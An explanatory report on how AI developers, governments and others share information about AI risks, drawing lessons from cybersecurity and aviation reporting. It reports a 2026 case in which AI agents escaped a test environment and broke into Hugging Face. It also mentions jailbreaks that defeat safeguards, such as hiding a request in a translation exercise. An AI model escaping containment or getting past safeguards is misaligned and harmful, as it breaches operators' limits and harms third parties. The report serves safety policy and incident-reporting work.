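# Sharing Information about AI Risks among Developers, Governments and Civil Society

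## Who knows what about AI risks, and what sharing means

Information sharing about AI risks is the exchange of knowledge about how advanced AI systems fail, how people attack or misuse them, and what dangerous things they can do. It takes place among developers, governments, outside researchers, civil society groups and businesses that use the systems. Most of it is voluntary. Cybersecurity and aviation have had such arrangements for decades, while those for AI mostly date from 2023 or later.

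Suppose testers at one developer find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets the company's model to explain steps in making a biological weapon even though the company trained it to refuse. Competing models have similar designs and training, so the same wording probably works on several of them. The company can fix its own model, but it must also decide who else, if anyone, needs to know.

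When a company finds a prompt that gets past its model's safeguards, rival developers need the exact wording to test their own models. A business that has built a medical chatbot on the model needs to know only that the flaw exists and whether to switch the chatbot off until it is fixed. A government agency would want to check whether a group it already watches has been trying the same thing. Outside researchers could test whether the fix also works against variants of the prompt. The company cannot simply publish the wording, because a person planning an attack would want it too.

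### What each party sees and lacks

Developers have the closest view of AI risks because they test their models before release and keep the logs afterwards. A small number of developers hold much of the security-critical knowledge about the most capable models, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda written by staff of the security company Irregular, the think tank RAND and other organisations. But developers cannot see each other's logs, and existing cybersecurity channels do not reliably carry reports of AI-specific failures between competitors, so a failure that one company discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors in AI models, bases its case for a shared centre on this gap, because the centre would let each developer see attack patterns and vulnerabilities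 that others had observed.

Governments have intelligence that no company can gather for itself, much of it classified, about foreign states that try to steal or sabotage AI models. Some governments also employ evaluators who test the models. But governments rely largely on companies to tell them what happens inside those companies.

Organisations that deploy AI are an easily overlooked source of information about its risks. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told a meeting of leaders in October 2026 that knowledge about the safety of the most advanced models comes mostly from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also encounter serious failures and near misses (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). Many of these trigger no duty to report. A bank whose AI agent does something alarming has a record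 of the event but may be unable to explain it, because the model belongs to another organisation.

Outside researchers and civil society groups find problems that a developer did not look for or had no reason to publicise. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) cites Ziad Obermeyer and his co-authors, who uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Such researchers rarely see internal test results and may not know which other products share the flaw they found.

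AI also harms people and companies that never chose to use it. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers publish AI models. The victim of such a break-in can work out what the intruder accessed, but needs the developer to say which model did it and under what instructions. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of this and similar events in 2026 only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, not from official reporting systems. GovAI takes this as a sign that those systems have serious gaps.

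### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading AI developers exchange safety and security information, tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, on which the table is based.

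| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
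| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing depends on trust, because participants give as well as receive and most of them could stop at any time. Incident reporting is usually based on a law, an order or an agreement, and what gets reported depends on how the rules define a reportable event. Incident response is operational work led by the affected developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff, with outside help if the incident is serious enough.

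The jailbreak shows what goes wrong when lawmakers treat these as the same thing. Suppose the developer warns its rivals through a private forum on the day of the discovery, before it knows how far the flaw reaches. Suppose also that the law treats any such warning as notice of a reportable incident, with a deadline and a possible penalty. The company's lawyers would advise it to keep quiet until it had finished investigating, and meanwhile its rivals would keep running models with the same flaw. The Forum expects companies to limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties. A government can also mistake collecting notices for responding to them, and have no staff able to act on what it receives.

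The Forum's members at the time of the brief (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are the sort of companies that reporting laws are meant to bind, so they benefit from a narrow definition of a reportable incident. The drawback of a narrow definition is that it can exclude incidents that ought to be reported. GovAI points out that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. But one can accept the Forum's distinction without accepting its preference for tight thresholds. A law can combine a broad reporting duty with a voluntary channel, provided it makes clear that a message in the channel does not by itself trigger the duty.

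### Flaws, threats, capabilities and events

The information people share varies as much as the channels they use. The Frontier Model Forum sorts this information into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a jailbreak, that someone can exploit to defeat a model's safeguards or disrupt its intended operation. A threat is a person or group trying to access or manipulate a model without permission, or a method for doing so. Gekker and colleagues mention North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs in the United States. If an AI company caught such an applicant, the signs that exposed them would be threat information that every competitor could use when hiring.

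A capability of concern is something a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, even if the model works as its developer built it and nothing has gone wrong. Test results showing that a new model can break into a well-defended network would count as information about such a capability, even if nobody outside the company had used the model yet.

Incidents and near misses are events, but definitions of them differ. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues defined an incident as any undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that "causes or could cause harm", which includes many events that harmed nobody. The Forum prefers to reserve formal reporting for events above a defined threshold and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. In this narrower usage, a near miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The break-in at Hugging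 Face was a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. If the test environment had contained the agents and only logged their attempts to get out, the same behaviour would have been a near miss. Other developers could have learned much the same lesson from it, but there would have been no victim to make it public.

### How the idea developed

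*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) asked whether AI could use elements of Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies in one industry tell each other about cyberattacks. AI researchers then published most of their work openly, so the report's concern differed somewhat from today's: it sought a way to hold some of that work back. Particularly hazardous capabilities would be shared only with organisations that met certain criteria, such as having established safety routines or agreeing to random inspection. If those organisations analysed the work and found no harm in wider release, it would then be published.

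By 2020 the concern had shifted from companies publishing too much to companies saying too little about their failures. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues gave an economic reason for this silence. A company that discloses an incident suffers the harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. They proposed that a neutral third party, working under non-disclosure agreements, collect incident reports and remove the names. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, already had a pilot database, but volunteers and contractors had compiled it by hand from public sources, so it contained only incidents that were already public.

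Companies first made a promise to a government about sharing information on AI risks on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to establish or join a forum for this purpose. They also agreed to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. The text set no deadline and did not specify which findings a company had to share.

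The ISAC idea then reached Congress, where a bipartisan Senate roadmap in 2024 asked committees to explore whether an AI-focused centre should link companies with the federal government. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, objected that a single team handling reports on every kind of AI risk might be overwhelmed. It urged legislators to consider separately how to share information about incidents, threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 also called for an AI-ISAC. *AI Integrity* criticises that plan for focusing on the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI and leaving out the companies that develop the most advanced models.

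Meanwhile, in March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms had signed their own voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The incidents of 2026 led governments to get involved again. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord under which they "will meet regularly" to set safety standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. A month later, Wong proposed that interested countries run a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, starting from a common set of incident categories, as reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

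### How experts rank it

Gekker and colleagues tried to establish how important information sharing is compared with other ways of making AI more secure. Their published lists rank it second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The method behind these ranks is worth examining before relying on them.

The researchers interviewed five experts, of 30 whom they had invited, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen workshop participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to a much steeper scale, on which a 3 counts as 1, a 4 as 10 and a 5 as 100, and took the average. Seven more experts estimated the effort that each project would need, and a search of public sources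 gave the number of existing efforts. Cost-effectiveness then followed from a formula:

$$CE = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The added 1 stands for the new project itself. The formula assumes that all efforts toward a goal, old and new, contribute equally.

The scale is so steep that one vote can change the ranking. With 14 scores, one participant changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by 6.4 points, and fewer than six points separate second place from fifth. The authors warn that small groups and the steep scale make the results sensitive to individual judgments. They also disclose commercial interests, though these are more relevant to other items. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits.

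A larger difficulty is that "information and incident sharing" was not one project when the experts scored it. The authors merged three.

| Project as scored | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence on threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A body for sharing across industry and government, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

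Of the three proposals, government intelligence ranked highest in importance, in second place, and the ISAC-like body came seventh. Government intelligence would pass from governments to developers, the opposite direction to an incident report. The incident protocols ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness. They were seventh by score but moved up because the ranking left out a higher-scoring project that was already on the importance list. The experts therefore did not judge any of the three to be both highly important and cost-effective. The ISAC-like body, the proposal with the longest history, did worst of the three on cost-effectiveness, either because it would take so much effort or because others were already working on it.

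## How cybersecurity shares threats and vulnerabilities

Most proposals for sharing information about AI risks borrow from cybersecurity, where companies and governments have exchanged warnings about attacks for more than 25 years. Companies in the same industry warn each other about attackers through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). People who find a flaw in a product usually tell the maker privately and publish after allowing time for a repair, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require companies to report serious attacks to the government once its implementing rule takes effect.

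### How an ISAC passes on a warning

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) originated in Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the banks, power grids and telephone networks that the government wanted to protect, so the government could not see attacks on them unless the owners reported them. The directive encouraged industry to create a single centre for pooling this information and left the design to the companies. Industries instead set up their own centres, beginning with the banks in 1999. ISACs now cover sectors such as electricity, health care and information technology, and they exchange warnings through the National Council of ISACs.

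Most ISACs are non-profits funded by membership fees, which are usually higher for larger members. The fees pay for analysts, a secure website and regular meetings. Members also agree to rules on how they will handle the information they receive.

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an invoice attached to an email, and it installs malicious software that tries to contact a server that the attacker controls. The bank's security team notices the connection, isolates the computer and looks for indicators, which are technical traces that another company could use to recognise the same attack. Here, the indicators are the server's address, the domain that sent the email and the file's hash (a short code that identifies exact copies of a file).

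The team then removes details that other companies do not need, such as the employee's name, the customers on the invoice and the layout of the bank's network. It writes up the indicators in STIX, a standard format that security software can read, and adds a label that limits how far recipients may pass them on. It then sends them to the ISAC, where analysts check that the server is malicious. One address may host hundreds of innocent websites, and every member that blocked it by mistake would lose access to them all. The analysts may find that two more banks received the same invoice. They then circulate a warning that does not name the bank that reported it.

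At another member bank, security software blocks the server's address. When an employee there opens the invoice, the malicious software cannot reach the server and the attack stalls.

The warning helps only if the attacker uses the same server or file again. Attackers can easily change either, so indicators quickly become outdated. Changing how they work is harder, so security teams also share descriptions of attackers' behaviour, often using terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added ATT&CK terms to its incident reporting form in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA hopes that better data will help it spot connections between attacks that would otherwise look separate.

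### What the traffic light labels mean

A bank will share less if it cannot control who receives its warning. The National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, a British government body, established the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of security teams, took charge of standardising it in 2015. The limits in the table come from the current version of the standard, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the examples continue the bank's story.

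| Label | Who may have the information | What the bank might label this way |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as those present at a meeting | Details of a break-in that is still going on |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A weakness in payment software that the maker has not yet repaired |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know | Signs of an attack that clients should look for on their own networks |
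| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of how a criminal group works |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | General advice about fake invoices |

The choice between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT matters most to a recipient that provides security services to others. Under AMBER it may warn its clients so they can protect themselves, while under AMBER+STRICT it must keep the information within its own organization.

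GREEN is easy to misjudge because its scope depends on what the sender means by "community". If the sender does not define the community, recipients should assume it is the whole cybersecurity and defence community. An AI developer that sent its rivals a working jailbreak under this label without defining the community would be allowing them to forward it to security staff worldwide.

Senders can add further restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get explicit permission. But the protocol has no means of enforcement. FIRST stresses that TLP is not a formal classification scheme and that its labels are not intended to affect freedom of information laws. A government agency that receives a document marked RED might therefore still have to release it, unless a legal exemption applies. Between companies, the main penalty for ignoring a label is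 losing the trust needed to receive future warnings.

### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The best public figures on threat sharing are about Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA created in 2016 after Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies, government agencies, ISACs and foreign partners use it to exchange indicators between their computers. Software screens each submission for personal information and sends anything doubtful to a human reviewer. CISA then hides the sender's identity and passes the indicator on in real time.

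The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department, reviews the service every two years. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) and include defensive measures, which are techniques for detecting or blocking an attack.

| Year | Participating organisations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
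|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, and DHS OIG blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit new participants. The volume of indicators swung more sharply than participation, and individual participants caused both the collapse and the recovery. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part, and the collection for federal users shrank by 99%.

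In March 2024 a commercial security platform joined AIS and began forwarding what its customers had detected. By the end of the year it had supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection, which all participants can use, and 83% of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform probably sent the same ones to both collections and the yearly total counted them twice. Without the platform, AIS would have carried about 1.5 million indicators in 2024 instead of 10.3 million.

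High volume did not guarantee useful warnings. In its review of 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing, DHS OIG judged that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Participants have since told CISA that they can handle the volume but struggle to identify what is relevant to their sector. Some of their security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so they have to choose among them. CISA now gives each indicator a score that participants can use to filter out likely false alarms.

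Nobody knows how many attacks AIS has prevented. DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those it interviewed called the service useful, but participants who had lost interest were presumably less likely to reply. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each organisation that took part in 2024. CISA told the inspectors that it had no immediate plans to close the service. CISA's *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* describes a broader platform that the agency has been developing to bring its threat-sharing services together.

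In 2023, CISA used a separate channel to share 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies. It shared none in 2024, having concluded that the channel's successes did not justify the cost of the technology and staff. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted rated government intelligence on threats as more important than an ISAC-like body. A developer can use classified intelligence only if the government declassifies the relevant part or clears the right employees to read it.

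### Do ISACs work?

The troubles of AIS are weak evidence about ISACs, which work differently. An ISAC's analysts select warnings for one industry, and its members meet and get to know each other, whereas an AIS participant receives a stream of data from strangers. However, the evidence that ISACs prevent attacks is mostly testimony.

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for technology companies, claims in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that ISACs have proven their worth to critical infrastructure. It observes that people once considered ISACs ineffective but now want to found a new one whenever they see a gap in information sharing. This is evidence of popularity rather than effectiveness, and it comes from an organisation that depends on its members' belief in the model. Better evidence would be hard to collect, because a bank that blocks a server after a warning rarely finds out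 whether the attacker would have targeted it or whether its other defences would have stopped the attack.

The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, shows how quickly a sharing arrangement can change when it depends on one funder. For years the federal government paid for much of its work, and more than 18,000 organisations, many of them small, could use it for free. CISA cut part of the money in March 2025 and ended its funding agreement on 30 September. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the ISAC, then began charging for membership.

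A state government can probably afford the fee, but a school district with one IT employee may not be able to, even though it has the least capacity to find threats by itself. If the district leaves, the other members no longer hear about attacks on it. Anyone planning a free sharing centre for AI would have to consider what happens to it after a change of government.

### Telling the maker about a flaw

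ISACs mainly share information about attackers. When someone finds a weakness in a product, usually only its maker can fix it, so everyone is safer if the maker learns of it before attackers do.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain request makes file-sharing software return other users' documents. She sends the vendor (the company that makes the software) enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor confirms it, identifies the affected versions and starts work on a patch. If the vendor does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

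A coordinator is especially useful if the flaw is in a component that dozens of vendors use in their products. It contacts all of them and tries to get them to release patches at the same time. Otherwise the first vendor to publish would alert attackers to a flaw that still existed in the other vendors' products.

The vendor or another authorised organisation then assigns the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE runs with government money. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in Log4j, record-keeping software that programmers had built into thousands of products. A hospital might have received warnings about it from fifty vendors. Its staff could use the shared number to recognise that the warnings all concerned the same problem and to look up which of their systems needed a patch.

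Finally, the vendor releases the patch and the researcher publishes her findings. People disagree about how long she should wait for the vendor. CERT/CC and Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, have set different deadlines.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days after the first attempt to contact the vendor | 90 days after reporting the flaw to the vendor |
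| If the vendor has no patch by then | Publishes anyway, with exceptions for special circumstances | Publishes anyway, but allows 14 more days if a patch is about to appear |
| If the vendor releases a patch in time | Agrees the timing with the vendor where possible | Waits 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | May publish earlier | Shortens the deadline to 7 days |

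Both are willing to publish before a patch exists, which can expose users to attack. But a vendor that could postpone publication indefinitely would have little reason to pay for a fix, and someone else might find and exploit the flaw in the meantime. Project Zero's additional 30 days give users time to install the patch. This protection is incomplete because skilled attackers can compare the patched and unpatched software to work out what the vendor changed.

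In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of publicly naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The announcement is meant for companies that build the product into their own products, because they often learned of a patch too late to prepare updates for their customers.

Deadlines seem to work with large vendors. By its own count, Project Zero reported 376 flaws under the 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and vendors had fixed 351 of them, or 93%, by early 2022. Most of those flaws were in products from companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, which employ large security teams, so small vendors may well do worse.

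On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE catalogue would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months just in time to avoid an interruption. Meanwhile, a group of CVE board members had announced a foundation to end the catalogue's dependence on a single government. In May, the European Union opened its own vulnerability database, which it had planned before MITRE's warning. Several catalogues would make the system less fragile, but if they gave the same flaw different numbers, the hospital would again have to work out which warnings described the same flaw.

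### Compulsory reporting under CIRCIA

A company can stay out of an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), and a victim of an attack can often keep it secret. To give the government a fuller picture of attacks on critical infrastructure, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. The law left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a proposed rule in April 2024. The text of the final rule is not yet public and may differ.

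The proposal described in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* would require a company to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If a hospital's staff concluded at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers had encrypted its patient records, the hospital would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report the incident. If it paid a ransom at noon on Friday, it would have until noon on Saturday to report the payment.

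Three days is rarely enough to understand an attack, so the hospital must also send supplementary reports as it learns more, until it has fully resolved the incident. To keep companies from having to report the same information to several agencies, CISA can agree with another federal agency that reports to that agency also count under CIRCIA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said much attention had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

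The proposal leaves out most near misses. An incident counts only if it "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the information on it and is substantial, for example because it seriously disrupts operations or affects safety. A hospital that blocks an attacker before he gets in would not have to report the attempt, even if he then moves on to a hospital with weaker defences. Hospitals would still have to share that kind of warning through an ISAC.

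CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors would have to comply with its proposed reporting rule, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. The law required a final rule within 18 months of the proposal, as *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains, but CISA missed that deadline in October 2025. It held town halls in June 2026 to gather more views, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). It then missed its own September target.

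The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, when Mascellino wrote that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. More than four and a half years after CIRCIA became law, it is too early to tell whether its compulsory reports make anyone safer. Lawmakers who copy its 72-hour limit for AI are adopting a requirement that nobody has tried at this scale.

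### How far the analogy with AI holds

The cybersecurity model suits AI best when attackers use the same methods against several companies. A criminal group that wants help writing malware may open accounts with three AI developers, using the same payment cards and similar prompts. The first developer to catch the group can pass these details to the others, just as the bank passed on the server's address. Mascellino quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying that one organization's detection protects another.

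Indicators shared among AI developers would also go stale, as they do in cybersecurity. An attacker can evade a filter for a jailbreak's exact wording by changing it slightly, just as a small change to a malicious file gives it a new hash. A description of the technique, such as hiding a forbidden request inside a translation exercise, would stay useful for longer.

IT-ISAC takes the analogy furthest, arguing that existing ISACs can handle AI threats and that the government's planned AI-ISAC is unnecessary. It points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing has no separate ISAC. This is a good argument about criminals who use AI against banks and hospitals, whose defenders already belong to ISACs. It does not settle who should handle flaws in the models themselves, because a bank's security team can block a server but cannot retrain another company's model.

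Those flaws also fit poorly with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which assumes that the vendor can produce a patch. Programmers can often correct a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, then test that the old attack no longer works. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned in training. The developer can add a filter or train the model to refuse the request, but this tends to make the attack less likely to succeed without ruling out variants. This makes it unclear when the flaw counts as repaired, and publishing the details after 90 days could help attackers exploit a model that is still vulnerable.

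If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot force users to replace their copies. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem, because a patch exists even though many people never install it. When a model has a capability of concern, there may be nothing to patch, and the people who most need to know about it may be the operators of the networks that the model could attack.

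Sharing information is also harder in some ways when few companies take part. A large ISAC can protect a member by leaving out its name, because a warning from "a bank" could have come from any of thousands. If only six companies build the most advanced models, the others may guess the source from the technical details, which may also reveal how a competitor trains or tests its models. AIS suffered badly when it lost a single large contributor, and an exchange among six developers would be even more vulnerable to losing one. But a small group can build trust more easily. Six security chiefs can meet regularly and talk under TLP:RED, which would be impractical for thousands of banks.

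The analogy is weakest when an AI system causes the harm. ISACs and CIRCIA treat the company that holds the information as the victim of an outside attacker. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had the fullest record of what the agents had done, but it also had the most to lose by sharing it, because the record could become evidence against the company.

Removing the source's name would not have helped either, because the name was part of what the victim needed to know. CIRCIA might not have filled the gap even if its rule had been in force, because the proposed duty to report falls on the company that experiences the incident. Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in if the rule covered it, but it is much less clear that OpenAI would have had to report what its own agents did to another company.

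## How aviation and nuclear power learn from near misses

Most reports shared through cybersecurity channels come from companies that were attacked. Pilots and nuclear plant operators often have to report their own mistakes, which is closer to the position of an AI developer whose model has misbehaved. American aviation encourages such reports by letting people submit them in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. Nuclear companies inspect each other's plants and compare the results in private. Both arrangements began in the 1970s, each after an accident that closely resembled an earlier near miss.

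### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The National Transportation Safety Board found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

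The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. But a pilot who reported breaking a rule would be confessing to the agency that could suspend her licence. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*), so it asked NASA to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying most of the cost.

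Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and climbs above her assigned altitude, towards another aircraft. Nobody is hurt, and she sends ASRS a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine it with any other reports of the same event. One of them may phone her to clear up a detail, which is why the form asks for her name.

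The staff then remove everything that could identify her. They destroy the original report and send back the top strip of the form, which has her name and the date and is her only proof that she reported.

She may need that proof because the FAA can learn of the mistake in other ways, such as from radar records. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that FAA rules prevent the agency from using her report against her. The agency can still use other evidence to find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets certain conditions.

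| What the pilot did | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|
| Misread a chart and reported it six days later | Yes, unless the FAA has found her in violation within the previous five years |
| Made the same mistake but waited three weeks after noticing it | No, because she had 10 days to report |
| Knowingly flew too low to get under the clouds | No, because the violation was deliberate |
| Made a mistake that led to an accident | No, because the waiver excludes accidents |
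| Carried illegal drugs | No, because the waiver excludes crimes |

The waiver also excludes events that reveal a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names, so nobody can escape responsibility for a crash by reporting it. Proposed safe harbours in AI would offer developers a similar bargain, but ASRS mainly protects individuals rather than their employers.

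### From 9,000 reports to 36 alerts

When a report reveals a hazard, ASRS alerts whoever has the authority to remove it. It uses Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for others. ASRS staff also discuss some hazards with the FAA in a monthly call. ASRS cannot order anyone to act. In 2023, after a For Your Information notice, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for an area in use.

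ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. In the first half of 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. It also publishes selected reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) carefully selects what it shares, whereas participants in Automated Indicator Sharing received millions of indicators and struggled to find the relevant ones. Careful selection requires people who understand the subject. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that ASRS fully processed only about 20% of its reports, and the system's director complained that its funding had been flat since 1997. A similar service for AI could easily collect more reports than its staff could analyse.

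NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several changes in how crews work, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. But it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Counting reports does not solve this problem, because the count can change for several reasons. Reports to a programme run by ACSF, a safety group for charter operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggested that the end of winter weather, better safety or less reporting might explain the fall.

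### What pooled flight data has achieved

Pilots can report only what they notice, but modern airliners also record their speed, altitude and control settings throughout each flight. Since 2007, airlines have pooled this data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, which also runs the CVE catalogue, combines and analyses the data without revealing which airline supplied what. If ten airlines each get a few warnings about high ground on the way into the same airport, each may blame its own crews, whereas the combined data would suggest a problem with the route.

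The board that oversaw ASIAS has since become the US Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies look for hazards that affect more than one company. In August 2025, the FAA proposed keeping what members submit secret indefinitely, unless the team approves its release. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team* (2025) argues that companies would otherwise hold back early findings that might prove wrong. The protection would not cover crimes, falsified records or reckless conduct. Companies could choose whether to adopt the safety measures the team recommends.

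The best-known claim for this kind of cooperation comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an older partnership between industry and government. The team says that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Pooled flight data can explain little of that fall, because ASIAS began only in 2007. The team worked mainly from investigations of past accidents in its first decade, so the fall is better evidence for studying crashes together than for sharing near misses.

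The later record is also good. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. During those years, however, the FAA tightened its rules on pilots' training and rest, and airlines replaced older aircraft. It is reasonable to think that sharing information through ASIAS helped, but nearly all large airlines joined, so there is no comparable group of non-members against which to measure its effect.

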